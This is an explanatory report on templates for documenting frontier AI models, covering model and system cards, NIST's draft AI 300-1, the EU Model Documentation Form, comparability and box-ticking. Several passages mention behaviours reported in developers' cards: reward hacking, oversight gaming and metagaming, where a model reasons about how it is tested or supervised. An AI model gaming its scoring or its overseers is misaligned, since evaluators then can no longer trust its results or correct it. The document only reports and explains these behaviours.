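# Standard templates and layered structure for documenting frontier AI models

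## What model cards, system cards and templates are

A model card is a structured document in which a developer records what one trained AI model is for, how they tested it, how well it performed and where it fails. A system card covers a model together with the filters, usage rules, access limits and other arrangements in place at its release. Companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually publish one or the other with each release, though each company arranges its documents differently.

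A template is a published list of the sections and fields that every document of a given type should contain. A field is a single entry, such as the licence or the amount of computing power used in training. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have drafted templates for AI models, hoping that readers who have learned to use one document can use the next and compare the two.

### The model card of 2019

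Eight researchers at Google and one at the University of Toronto proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The paper circulated in October 2018 and was presented at a conference in January 2019, so people usually date it to 2019. By then, other researchers had found systematic errors in commercial software for recognising faces, predicting crime and detecting abusive comments, but only after companies had put the products to use and people had complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with colleagues that such products made more errors on darker-skinned women. The models' documentation, where it existed, gave little warning of these errors.

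Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish such breakdowns at release, in a one- to two-page record with nine sections. The table below lists the sections alongside one of the paper's two worked examples, a card for a program that detects whether a face in a photograph is smiling.

| Section | What the developer records | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a neural network pretrained on face recognition, then tuned to detect smiles |
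| Intended Use | Intended uses and users, and uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity may all matter; the tests cover age and gender |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
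| Evaluation Data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training Data | The same detail if possible, a minimum if not | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures; the developers inferred nothing new about them |
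| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice | No labels for race or skin type; gender recorded as male or not male |

The smile detector's documentation fits on one page and reports uneven results. Among the faces the detector classed as smiling, the share that were not smiling was much higher for older men than for any other group. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole than among women. Mitchell and colleagues use these figures to advise, on the same page, that the detector might suit an app that picks cheerful moments out of an album, where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, but might be a poor choice for a varied public.

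"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) compares model cards to the datasheets of the electronics industry, in which a manufacturer gives a component's performance under stated test conditions. The card's section on out-of-scope uses borrows from warning labels on food and toys. People often compare model cards to nutrition labels, which the paper mentions only as a format for describing datasets. For a template, the nutrition label is the better comparison, because every producer fills in the same rows, in the same units, for the same quantity of food. A shopper can see which of two packets has less saturated fat without knowing what saturated fat is.

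The 2019 proposal was looser than that and let developers tailor the sections to the model. A company could leave out proprietary details of its training, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that full disclosure about training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". They hoped that, once cards became standard, prospective users could make informed comparisons between models. But they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. In their view, a card's usefulness depended on its writer's integrity, and they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it.

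### From the model to the system

Many products run on several models. A social network may rank posts with separate models for text, images and video, along with ordinary software and human reviewers, and a model card for any one of these models does not describe how the parts work together. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues, Meta, 22 February 2022) proposed a "system card" for such cases. The card opens with an overview page containing a short description and a diagram of the components. From there, the reader can open the details of each component, including a model card for each model. The card can also include a walkthrough that follows one example input through the system, and the reader may alter the input to see what changes.

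Procope and colleagues foresaw two problems that remain. Developers constantly retrain and replace models, so someone has to keep updating the card, largely by hand. An attacker could also use a detailed card to reverse-engineer the system. To reduce the risk of attack, the paper proposed giving different readers different amounts of information. A user might learn which personal data the system uses and how to opt out, while a specialist would see enough to assess the models. Each version of the same information, written at a given depth or for readers with a given level of access, is a layer.

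OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card, published in March 2023, used "system" to mean a single large language model and its safeguards, whereas Meta's proposal had used it to mean a group of models working together. The card covered the dangers that OpenAI and outside experts had looked for, and the measures OpenAI took before launch, including usage policies and monitoring for abuse. Frontier developers now use the term in OpenAI's sense.

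The same model can be released as more than one system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two systems built on one underlying model. Anthropic adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology to Fable and offers it to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research have to apply. A card in the 2019 style would describe only the one model. But a reader who wants to know whether the product will help a stranger break into a computer needs a separate answer for each system, and an answer that doesn't name the system is useless for that purpose.

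Developers do not consistently distinguish between "model card" and "system card", so readers cannot infer a document's scope from its name. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has the printed title "System Card" but refers to itself as "this model card" in the text. Google uses "model card" throughout, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of more than fifty cards, defines them as "simple, structured overviews" of how Google designed and evaluated a model.

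### What developers publish in late 2026

Documentation for frontier models is now much longer than one to two pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 at 319 pages. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts its September successor at more than 200. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns such documents into trading cards, counts 28,000 words in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

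| Developer and document | Date (2026) | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 319 pages | At least eight numbered sections, with subdivisions down to the fourth level |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | More than 200 pages | An executive summary, then alignment risk and cyber evaluations among other topics |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | About 28,000 words | A change log; sections include Alignment, and Verbalized Metagaming and Oversight Gaming |
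| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | A web page | Headings include Known Limitations and Acceptable Usage |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | August | About 40 pages | Twelve numbered sections, then references |

Meta, where the system card began, issues cards too, most recently in Free Systems' collection one for Muse Spark 1.3 from September.

Even the lengths are hard to compare, since some are given in pages and one in words. At 500 words to the page, OpenAI's card would fill about 56 pages before any charts, so Anthropic's are probably several times as long. The headings also have little in common. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the numbered sections of Anthropic's November card: a summary of training, evaluations under the company's safety policy (including biological threats), cybersecurity, safeguards and harmlessness, and the model's safety when it acts as an agent. Nearly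 all of these concern dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. None of the headings is for performance by age, gender and skin type, which was the main focus of the 2019 card.

Google's cards are closest to the old form. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) promises "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. Google keeps its cards short partly by referring readers to other cards. For example, the Acceptable Usage entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* sends the reader to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. xAI puts policy in its Grok 4.6 card, where it promises never to move a user to a weaker model without telling them and warns against unsupervised use in medicine, law and finance.

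These documents also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released in June, gained a list of corrections two days later. One correction changed the setting at which Fable 5 had scored best on the Vending-Bench benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained a change log within a week, where OpenAI clarified, among other things, which of its alignment tests it had built after training. Anyone who quotes a figure from a card should note the version's date.

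### Comparability

Comparability is the degree to which a reader can draw valid conclusions about the differences between two documents. It takes three steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. Both developers answer the same question. If one reports how often its model refuses harmful requests and the other reports how often its model refuses harmless ones, the two figures may sit under the same heading and have nothing to do with each other.
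2. Both measure the answer in the same way: the same test, the same version of the model, and similar elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts that the testers used to draw out the model's ability.
3. The difference between the answers means something. It has to be larger than chance would produce, and it has to bear on a decision that the reader might take.

The second worked example in the 2019 paper passes all three. It is a card for a program that scores comments for toxicity, with results for versions 1 and 5. Mitchell and colleagues tested both versions with the same measure on the same artificial sentences, in which they had swapped words for different identities. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and version 5 did better. The difference mattered because users of version 1 had complained about this problem.

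That comparison was easy because the same people ran both tests. Frontier developers can make similar comparisons among their own models. Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 clearly beats the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cybersecurity tests. Comparing models from different companies is harder, usually because the tests differ. xAI reused the refusal test from its Grok 4 card for Grok 4.20, so readers can compare those two models. But the test is an internal dataset that competitors cannot run, so even a similar refusal rate from a competitor comes from different questions. The Grok 4.6 card states that its results are for the final deployed version of the model unless noted otherwise. Without such a statement, readers cannot know whether a score describes the released product.

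The third step is the easiest to forget. Suppose that one developer reports 94% on a test of 200 questions and another reports 96% on the same test under the same conditions. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200 + 0.96 × 0.04 / 200) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap is 2 points. Chance could easily account for it, and a buyer who chose the second model on this evidence would be choosing more or less at random. A bigger test would settle whether the gap is real. It would not settle whether anyone should care, which depends on what the questions are and what the buyer wants the model to do.

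### Box-ticking

A template can guarantee that an entry exists, but not that it is useful. Box-ticking means filling in a field in a way that satisfies the form but tells the reader nothing useful. The two invented entries that follow are for a field headed "Known limitations".

> Developer A: The model may sometimes produce inaccurate output. Users should verify important information.

> Developer B: On 400 questions about medicines, the model gave a wrong dose 22 times (5.5%), mostly for children. Do not use it for paediatric dosing.

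A's entry is true of every language model, so it cannot help anyone choose between models or decide which tasks not to use this one for. B's entry gives a pharmacist a reason to act. A reviewer who only counted completed fields would score the two the same. B's entry may also make B look worse than A, which admitted no specific weakness, and that gives developers a motive to write like A.

Real entries tend to mix generic statements with specific ones. Under Known Limitations for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind mentions "general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations", which would fit any rival's card. The same entry also gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 and warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, which a developer building a news product on Gemini could use. The pointer to an older card for the rest is harder to classify, because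 it is useful only if that card has a proper answer that still holds for the new model.

### Writing, filling in and judging a template

Documenting a model involves three jobs. An official or a standards committee writes the template, deciding which fields to require and how tightly to define them. A loosely defined field invites entries like A's, while a tightly defined one may not fit next year's models. Staff at the developer then fill in the template, usually close to a launch and with trade secrets to keep. The person who judges the result may be a regulator, a researcher, or an engineer at a downstream provider, which is a company that builds its own AI product on another company's model. That engineer may have an afternoon to choose between two suppliers. All three jobs now exist in practice, since the European Union published a Model Documentation Form in 2025 and the US standards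 institute NIST issued draft templates in 2026. People in each job need to know which fixed sections and layered summaries would let the engineer make a sound choice, and which would only produce more entries like A's.

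## Choosing what the document covers and which sections are required

A template's author has to decide what the document describes before choosing its fields. It can describe a trained model, a deployed system, one evaluation, or the company responsible for all three. Frontier developers tend to mix the four in a single card, so readers can easily mistake a fact about one for a fact about another.

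The newsletter tairc, in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, describes a review team that receives all three documents from a supplier but may still be unable to tell which model the supplier tested, or whether the results hold for the product on offer. If a company replaces the model behind an unchanged chat window, the old test results may no longer apply. If it keeps the model but lets it browse the web, the model card is still accurate but the risks have changed. tairc recommends assigning every claim to a specific record. The model's record holds its intended uses, the system's record holds the configuration that users get, and the evaluation's record holds each result with its method and the exact version tested. One publication can contain all three records if readers can separate them.

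Facts about the company, such as who signs off on a release, change less often than models do. Copying them into every model card makes the cards longer, and the copies eventually become inconsistent. A single company document that every card links to would work better.

### Why NIST's draft stops at the model

In July 2026 NIST published AI 300-1, a draft of a voluntary standard that it hopes to see adopted internationally. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and one for models. It defines a model as only its architecture, meaning the design of the network, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This excludes guardrail classifiers, separate programs that read a model's output and block some of it. The European Union's Model Documentation Form also describes a model.

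This boundary separates two kinds of refusal that a user may not be able to tell apart. A developer can train the model to decline a request for a nerve agent recipe, which changes the parameters, or leave the model willing to answer and put a classifier behind it. NIST's draft template has a field where a developer may record refusal training, but none for the classifier. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the two systems built on one model, would therefore share one document.

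NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier plan for the draft, left system documentation as a natural extension for later because it was "less thoroughly studied and implemented" and so harder to standardise. In the 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz add that they see no principled basis for including some parts of a system beyond the model and excluding others, and they invite reviewers to suggest one.

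The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, had already objected to the outline. The civil-society project CADE reports in *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* that the Center argued that many of the most significant risks arise from the way components interact, and pointed to several existing research frameworks for documenting systems. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), by two of the Center's own researchers, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting data, models, systems and methods, along with 21 studies of such frameworks in use. The number of proposals supports the Center's position, but fewer studies examine them in use, so a standards body has some reason to wait for evidence from practice.

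NIST's 2026 draft meets some of the Center's smaller requests, though the Center's comments may not be the cause. The Center wanted NIST to distinguish between datasets for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, and the draft now has a separate entry for each use of a dataset. The Center also noted that "robustness" can mean either resistance to attack or steady performance in changed conditions, and the draft's robustness field covers both. But the draft lacks the field the Center requested for whether the training and test data overlap, and it keeps systems out of scope.

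*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, describes a hypothetical public health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The engineers make a separate checking model more sensitive to such questions and add a line to the chatbot's standing instructions, but they don't change the chatbot's own parameters. A document that follows NIST's definition would be the same before and after the fix, although a hospital that recommends the chatbot would want to know about both the fault and the repair. The paper makes the same point about assistants that search a company's files, where the risk often depends more on who may open which files than on the model.

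NIST is right that the boundary of a system is hard to draw. A template can work around this by requiring each developer to list which components it tested together and which it left out. OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 came close to this. As tairc notes, GPT-5 was a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them, and the card stated which of these models its main evaluations covered. Such a statement is useful to readers even if another company draws its boundary elsewhere.

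### A card for one task and a card for every task

When a model does one job, a card that covers only the model can give a buyer most of the information they need. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Its headings stay close to the 2019 form and include architecture, data, training, evaluation, demographic performance, intended uses and known limitations. Technology companies, governments and child-protection charities use such classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images.

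Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the 2019 paper, is among the writers who welcomed the card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point to the card's results by race. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. They argue that such figures help an organisation decide where to set the threshold for flagging an image and when to bring in a human reviewer.

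The card works because the classifier takes one kind of input and answers one question, so it can make only two kinds of error. It can miss an abusive image or flag an innocent one, and lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false flags. A few tables are enough to cover both errors and how they change with the threshold.

Readers still cannot compare the classifier with its rivals, because the makers of those rivals publish no cards. Even if they did, they could not simply run OpenAI's test, because its images came from past cases that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children holds under access controls. A template would settle which figures to report, but it would not fix the shortage of common test data.

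The field for intended use is hard to fill in for a general-purpose model because people use such models for almost anything. NIST's default fields allow one set of results for each task, labelled with the relevant use. If a developer reports two error rates for each of ten groups of people, that makes 20 figures for one task and 1,000 for 50 tasks, and customers will still use the model for other tasks. Developers can therefore cover only a sample of tasks, and each chooses its own, which is one reason frontier cards have so little in common.

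Error rates also don't measure much of what people fear from these models. A model that gives a stranger correct instructions for making a pathogen has succeeded at a task its developer never intended. To record that risk, a card needs fields for dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them. A model-only template is therefore a poor fit for the models that pose the most risk of this kind, because they have the greatest need for system-level fields.

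### What "shall" and "should" commit a developer to

Amironesei and Dunietz follow standards bodies in using "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permission, and "can" for possibility. Adopting the standard is voluntary, so a "shall" binds only developers that claim to conform to it. Their claim is false if they fail to meet a "shall" requirement, but they can ignore a "should" and still truthfully claim conformity.

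The model template has eight top-level fields, which the draft calls root fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. Only the first is required. Governance is recommended, and the other six are optional.

An annex contains a stricter "default profile". A profile is a set of extra or altered fields for one kind of model or use, and NIST meant this one to suit most cases. It breaks the eight fields into about sixty subfields, most of them recommended or optional. It also changes five of the optional fields to recommended and makes the licence compulsory for any model that outsiders can use under set terms.

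Even so, a developer could conform to the default profile by disclosing very little. For a public model, it would have to identify the model, describe it briefly, give the document a version number and state the licence. It would also have to state any retirement date or attribution requirement it had set. It would not have to publish any test results. The profile requires a version identifier for a dataset that outsiders can use, but only recommends one for a model. This may be a mistake, since the cross-references in those rows point to the wrong subfields.

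The draft is firmer about where information goes. If a developer includes a field, the entry must match the field's description and contain nothing irrelevant to it. If the document contains information that belongs in a field, that field must be present and must hold the information or a reference to it. Readers who found nothing under Evaluation could then conclude that the document reported no tests. At present they have to search, because developers file the same information under many names (one survey found usage details under 97 different headings). The rules allow references to other documents, so Google's practice of sending readers to the card for an earlier model could conform.

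The draft also lists trade-offs that a documentation team will face:

- Informativeness against judiciousness, which here means leaving out what the public does not need or should not see. Details of the training data may help a buyer while exposing the people whose records are in it.
- Informativeness against readability and upkeep. A thorough document may overwhelm non-experts, and it costs more to write and maintain.
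- Informativeness against freshness. The more a document contains, the harder it is to keep current.
- Continuous documentation against a manageable workload. Recording decisions throughout development gives better results and takes more of everyone's time.

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that each organisation decide what its documentation covers and which sections are required according to its own context and objectives. This is sensible advice for a team planning its work, but it makes documents from different organisations harder to compare. A company that cares most about secrecy and one that cares most about winning the trust of hospitals will publish different amounts, and both will have followed the recommendation.

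### Which topics the templates share

Other researchers have chosen their fields by different methods. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) combines topics from existing cards, an annex of the EU's AI Act and a Stanford University transparency index, and weights each topic by its importance for safety. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Comprehensive Responsible AI Model Card Framework (CRAI-MCF), which has 217 items, called parameters, sorted into eight modules. The items come from the documentation of 240 popular AI projects and from earlier frameworks. The baseline was the card template of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The template includes sections for evaluation, limitations and environmental impact, which developers leave blank most often, according to audits the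 paper cites.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues' Hazard-Aware System Card focuses on faults and repairs. It has three essential parts: a blueprint of the system, an analysis of hazards before release, and a record of the flaws fixed in the current version. Describing the inference engine, hosting platform and similar components is optional, so that companies can add detail without exposing trade secrets.

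The table compares the four. For NIST, the first entry is the status in the base template and the second is the status in the default profile.

| Topic | NIST AI 300-1 | AI Transparency Atlas (share of score) | CRAI-MCF module | Hazard-Aware System Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Required; required | Model Details, 15% | Model Details | Models used and their versions |
| Intended use | Optional; recommended | Intended Use, 10% | Model Use | Intent and scope |
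| Licence and terms | Optional; required if outsiders can use the model under set terms | No row | Model Details | Not listed |
| Design | Optional; recommended | Architecture, 4% (within Model Details); inputs and outputs, 6% | Model Details | Architecture of the whole system |
| Training and its data | Optional; recommended | Model Data, 15% | Data; Training | Links to the origin of the data |
| Performance on ordinary tasks | Optional; recommended | No row | Performance & Limitations | Not an essential part, but in the machine-readable version |
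| Risks and harmful behaviour | Part of evaluation; recommended if the public record traces harm to this or a similar model | Critical Risk, 20%; Safety Evaluation, 25% | Broader Implications; Performance & Limitations | Hazard log, with a probability for each hazard |
| Safeguards outside the model | Out of scope | Risk Mitigations, 4% | No module of its own | Guardrails for each hazard |
| Upkeep and incidents | Optional; recommended | No row | Feedback | Flaws fixed in this version, with identifiers |
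| Company practices | Recommended; recommended | No row | No module of its own | Governance contacts, in the machine-readable version |
| Energy and hardware | No field | Model Implementation and Sustainability, 5% | Training; Performance & Limitations | Hosting platform, optional |

All four templates cover the model's identity, intended use, design, training data and risks, so a template writer could start from those five topics with little dispute. The templates differ elsewhere because their designers wanted the document for different purposes. Only the hazard card requires a probability for each hazard, because it is meant for engineers to act on. NIST's template has a field for who funded the model, and the Atlas has a row for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

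The largest gap is in the Atlas, which gives none of its 100 points for how well the model does its ordinary work, although Mamirov and colleagues list primary benchmarks among the essential fields in their own proposal. A developer could publish no capability results and still get full marks. The schema's size is also unclear, since the text mentions 23 subsections while the table of weights lists 36. Anyone reusing the schema should use the 36, whose weights add up to 100.

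### How much each field should count

Some designers weight their fields to show developers who are short of time what to fill in first. The Atlas weights are based on judgement. The training dataset has the largest weight of any single row, at 7 points. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), deception, child safety and architecture are worth 4 points each. The list of hardware is worth 2. Energy use and the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, are worth 1 each.

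CRAI-MCF uses frequency. Each parameter's weight is the share of the 240 projects that documented it, so an item found in 24 projects weighs 0.1. A module counts as sufficiently documented when the weights of its completed parameters reach a threshold:

threshold = S × (observed share + design share) / 2

S is the total weight of the module's parameters. The observed share reflects how much of the documentation in all 240 projects falls within the module, and the design share is the module's portion of the full list of parameters. In the worked example from Yang and colleagues, S is 2.4 and the shares are 0.18 and 0.14, so the threshold is 2.4 × (0.18 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.384. A project that has filled in parameters weighing 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05 has a total of 0.26, which is below the threshold. Filling in two more, weighing 0.08 and 0.06, raises the total to 0.40, so the project passes.

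That threshold is 16% of the module's total weight. Each kind of share adds up to 100% across the eight modules, so the average threshold is 12.5%. A module can therefore pass with most of its content missing. The threshold has to be fairly low because no project documents everything on such a long list, but it is generous to call a module that meets it "sufficient".

The weights also reproduce existing habits. Yang and colleagues state that their weights measure how common an item is, not how important it is, yet they advise teams to fill in the heaviest items first. When they checked 80 more projects, Feedback, the module that covers incident reports, was persistently among the least documented. Because few projects report incidents, incident reports have little weight, and a team that follows the weights may reach the threshold before getting to them. Mamirov and colleagues set weights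 by judgement, which lets them make neglected topics count, but somebody has to defend each number, and another team would have chosen differently.

### Short core or long list

A short list of fields is quick to fill in and easy to check, while a long one leaves less to the developer's discretion but goes out of date sooner. CRAI-MCF is meant to combine the advantages of both by fixing only its eight modules and nesting everything else beneath them, up to five levels deep. When there were fewer modules, unrelated topics ended up under one heading, and when there were more, readers had to follow too many cross-references.

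In a test of CRAI-MCF, 23 practitioners from industry and universities compared the original documentation of three language models with a CRAI-MCF version. They found the CRAI-MCF version quicker to understand in 58 of 62 answers and preferred to consult it in 61 of 63. Fifteen of the 23 preferred one of the two most detailed levels. This is modest evidence that people will accept a long list under a short set of headings. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, and the study did not time participants or measure whether anyone chose a better model as a result.

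NIST keeps its base template short and leaves the detail to profiles, which anyone may write for a field of work, a type of model or a country's laws. A profile may add fields, make optional fields required and set rules for filling fields in, but it may not loosen the base template. Amironesei and Dunietz give the example of a privacy policy, which a profile for medical datasets would probably require and one for astronomical images would leave optional. Similarly, a group of hospitals could write a profile for general-purpose models that requires test results and adds a field for safeguards outside the model. A certification scheme could treat every "should" in a profile as a requirement.

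Profiles can also make documents harder to compare, despite the shared core. Two documents that conform to different profiles only have to share what the base template requires, which is enough to identify the model. Developers have to state whether they claim conformity to the base template or to a named profile, and readers should check this before comparing documents. For general-purpose models, one widely used profile would be more useful than several good ones.

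### Entries for what a developer will not publish

Any long list of required information draws the objection that some of it is secret. BSA, a software trade group, asked for a tiered approach and protection of sensitive proprietary information in *US* (2025), its comments on NIST's outline. In its 2026 draft, NIST tells developers to leave such information out of public documents, but the draft has no general rule requiring them to note the omission.

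An empty field could mean that the developer never ran the test, that it withheld the result, or that the test does not apply to the model. tairc suggests that a public document can state what kind of information is withheld, why, and who may see it, and can distinguish an existing result from an evaluation that was never run. Two invented entries for a field on biological misuse show the difference.

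> Developer A: We tested the released version in September. We withhold the results because they would show which questions get past our safeguards. Two outside evaluators have the full report.

> Developer B: Not tested. We ran out of time before launch and plan to test in January.

Neither entry contains a score, but a buyer learns more from each than from a blank field. If A later claimed never to have tested the model, A's entry would contradict that claim. A template writer can get entries like these by requiring an answer in every core field and accepting "withheld, because" as a valid one. The burden is small, although a lazy developer can give the same stock reason everywhere.

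### Risks that nobody foresaw

The most serious argument against fixed fields is that they reflect the concerns of the year they were written. The 2019 model card template focuses on how a model performs for different groups of people and has no field for jailbreaks. A frontier developer that followed its nine sections today would have to put most of what matters about its model under Ethical Considerations and Caveats.

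Even newer schemas omit some topics that developers now report. Before designing the Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 and noted that it covered interpretability (studies of a model's internal workings), reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring without doing the task) and the possible welfare of the model itself. None of the three has a row in their table, so Anthropic could delete that material without lowering its score. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on metagaming, which means a model reasoning, in its written-out thoughts, about how people are testing or supervising it. The closest row in the Atlas is the one for deception. A rigid template could make such sections rarer, since staff with a week until launch will work on the fields the template includes. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

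The usual reply is that a template can require a fixed set of sections and let developers add others. NIST's draft lets developers add their own top-level fields. Under its default profile, they may also split the risk analysis field into one subfield per risk, with names they choose. OpenAI could report its findings on metagaming in such a subfield and still conform to the draft.

A free-form section does little to help readers compare models. The CLeAR framework, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues cite as a standard that most cards don't yet meet, calls for documentation to be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Models are easier to compare when their documentation uses the same fields, while an actionable entry often has to fit one product and one reader's decision. A writer can make a free-form section actionable, but when each developer describes a new behaviour in its own way,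 readers can't tell which model does it more.

The Hazard-Aware System Card suggests easing this by fixing the form of an entry and leaving its subject open. In the health chatbot example, the fault gets an identifier, ASH-2025-0142, and a one-line description. The change log records the date, what the engineers changed and which parts of the card they updated. A new kind of misbehaviour could be recorded in the same form on the day someone discovered it. For a frontier model, a template writer would want to add how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. The identifiers are weaker because no central body issues them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that each company assign its own, and they concede that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. Two companies with the same fault would probably give it different identifiers.

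Free sections also make omissions hard to interpret. When OpenAI reports on metagaming and another developer does not, that developer may have tested for it and found nothing, or may not have tested for it at all. It would help to add a required field to the core where developers list the behaviours they tested for and did not find.

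## Filling in a fixed form: the EU Model Documentation Form

The European Union's Model Documentation Form leaves developers far fewer choices than NIST's draft, which leaves most choices to them. The form has eight parts with fixed fields, many of which take only a tick, a date or a number.

The form helps providers meet two duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text of the article as amended to July 2026, sets out both duties. "Providers" is the Act's word for those who put a model on the market. A provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and hand it over on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. It must also make available to downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities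 and limitations and to meet their own obligations. A separate annex to the Act lists the minimum contents for each duty.

Independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help providers comply with the EU AI Act. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), and the final version on 10 July 2025. The March draft introduced the Model Documentation Form. Oliver and Bommasani, who led the working group on transparency, presented it in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a way to record everything in one place. Transparency is one of the Code's three chapters, alongside copyright and safety.

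In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani introduce a final text that is stricter than the draft in some places and looser in others. The draft promised downstream providers extra information "in a timely manner", and the final chapter sets a limit of 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. But a provider that builds on someone else's model no longer has to link to that model's documentation, only to name the model.

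Any provider may use the form. Companies that sign the chapter commit to recording all the information listed in the form, but they may use a different layout. A company that fine-tunes another company's model documents only its own changes. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models.

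### What goes in each part

The table sorts the fields by the kind of entry they take. The numbers in brackets are the recommended lengths in words.

| Part | Ticks and ranges | Dates and figures | Free text and links |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | None | First release; release on the EU market | Provider's legal name; model name and versions; evidence of authenticity; models it builds on |
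| Model properties | Input and output types; size in one of eight ranges | Number of parameters; largest input and output | Architecture (20); design and the reasons for it (100) |
| Distribution and licences | None | None | Channels; licence; other assets released, such as training code |
| Use | None | None | Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses (200); suitable or unsuitable types of system (300); means of integration, hardware and software (100 each) |
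| Training process | None | None | Stages and methods (400); reasons for key choices (200) |
| Data | Types of data; six categories of source | Number of data points | How the provider obtained the data (300); scope (200); processing (300); checks for unsuitable data (400) and for bias (200) |
| Computing resources | Training time in one of four ranges | Days; hardware days; number of operations | Method of measurement |
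| Energy | None | Megawatt-hours for training; operations for a sample task after training | Methods (100 for training) |

The form's recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, roughly a ninth of the length of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. A provider can write "N/A" in some fields. If it cannot estimate its energy use because a hardware or cloud supplier withheld the figures, it has to state what information is missing, which is a limited form of the "withheld, because" entry.

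The fillable version of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is a word-processor file. Its fields for computing power and energy specify the unit and precision, typically two significant figures, but not the measurement method. The Act allows the Commission to adopt rules for measuring both so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Until it does, each provider describes its own method.

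### Which readers receive what

Three columns beside the fields show whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The form has 45 separately marked entries, and 23 of them are for downstream providers. These include everything under Use, most of the general information, the licence type, the model's size range, and the types and sources of data. Downstream providers get nothing from the parts on the training process, computing resources or energy.

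Different readers sometimes get the same fact at different levels of precision, which is a simple kind of layering. The AI Office receives the exact number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream providers see only a range. For training compute, the AI Office gets the amount to two significant figures, and national authorities get the order of magnitude.

Model providers are supposed to give downstream providers the entries meant for them without being asked. The AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs, and national authorities must do so through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. The AI Office therefore can't simply collect every form and build a table of all the models on the market.

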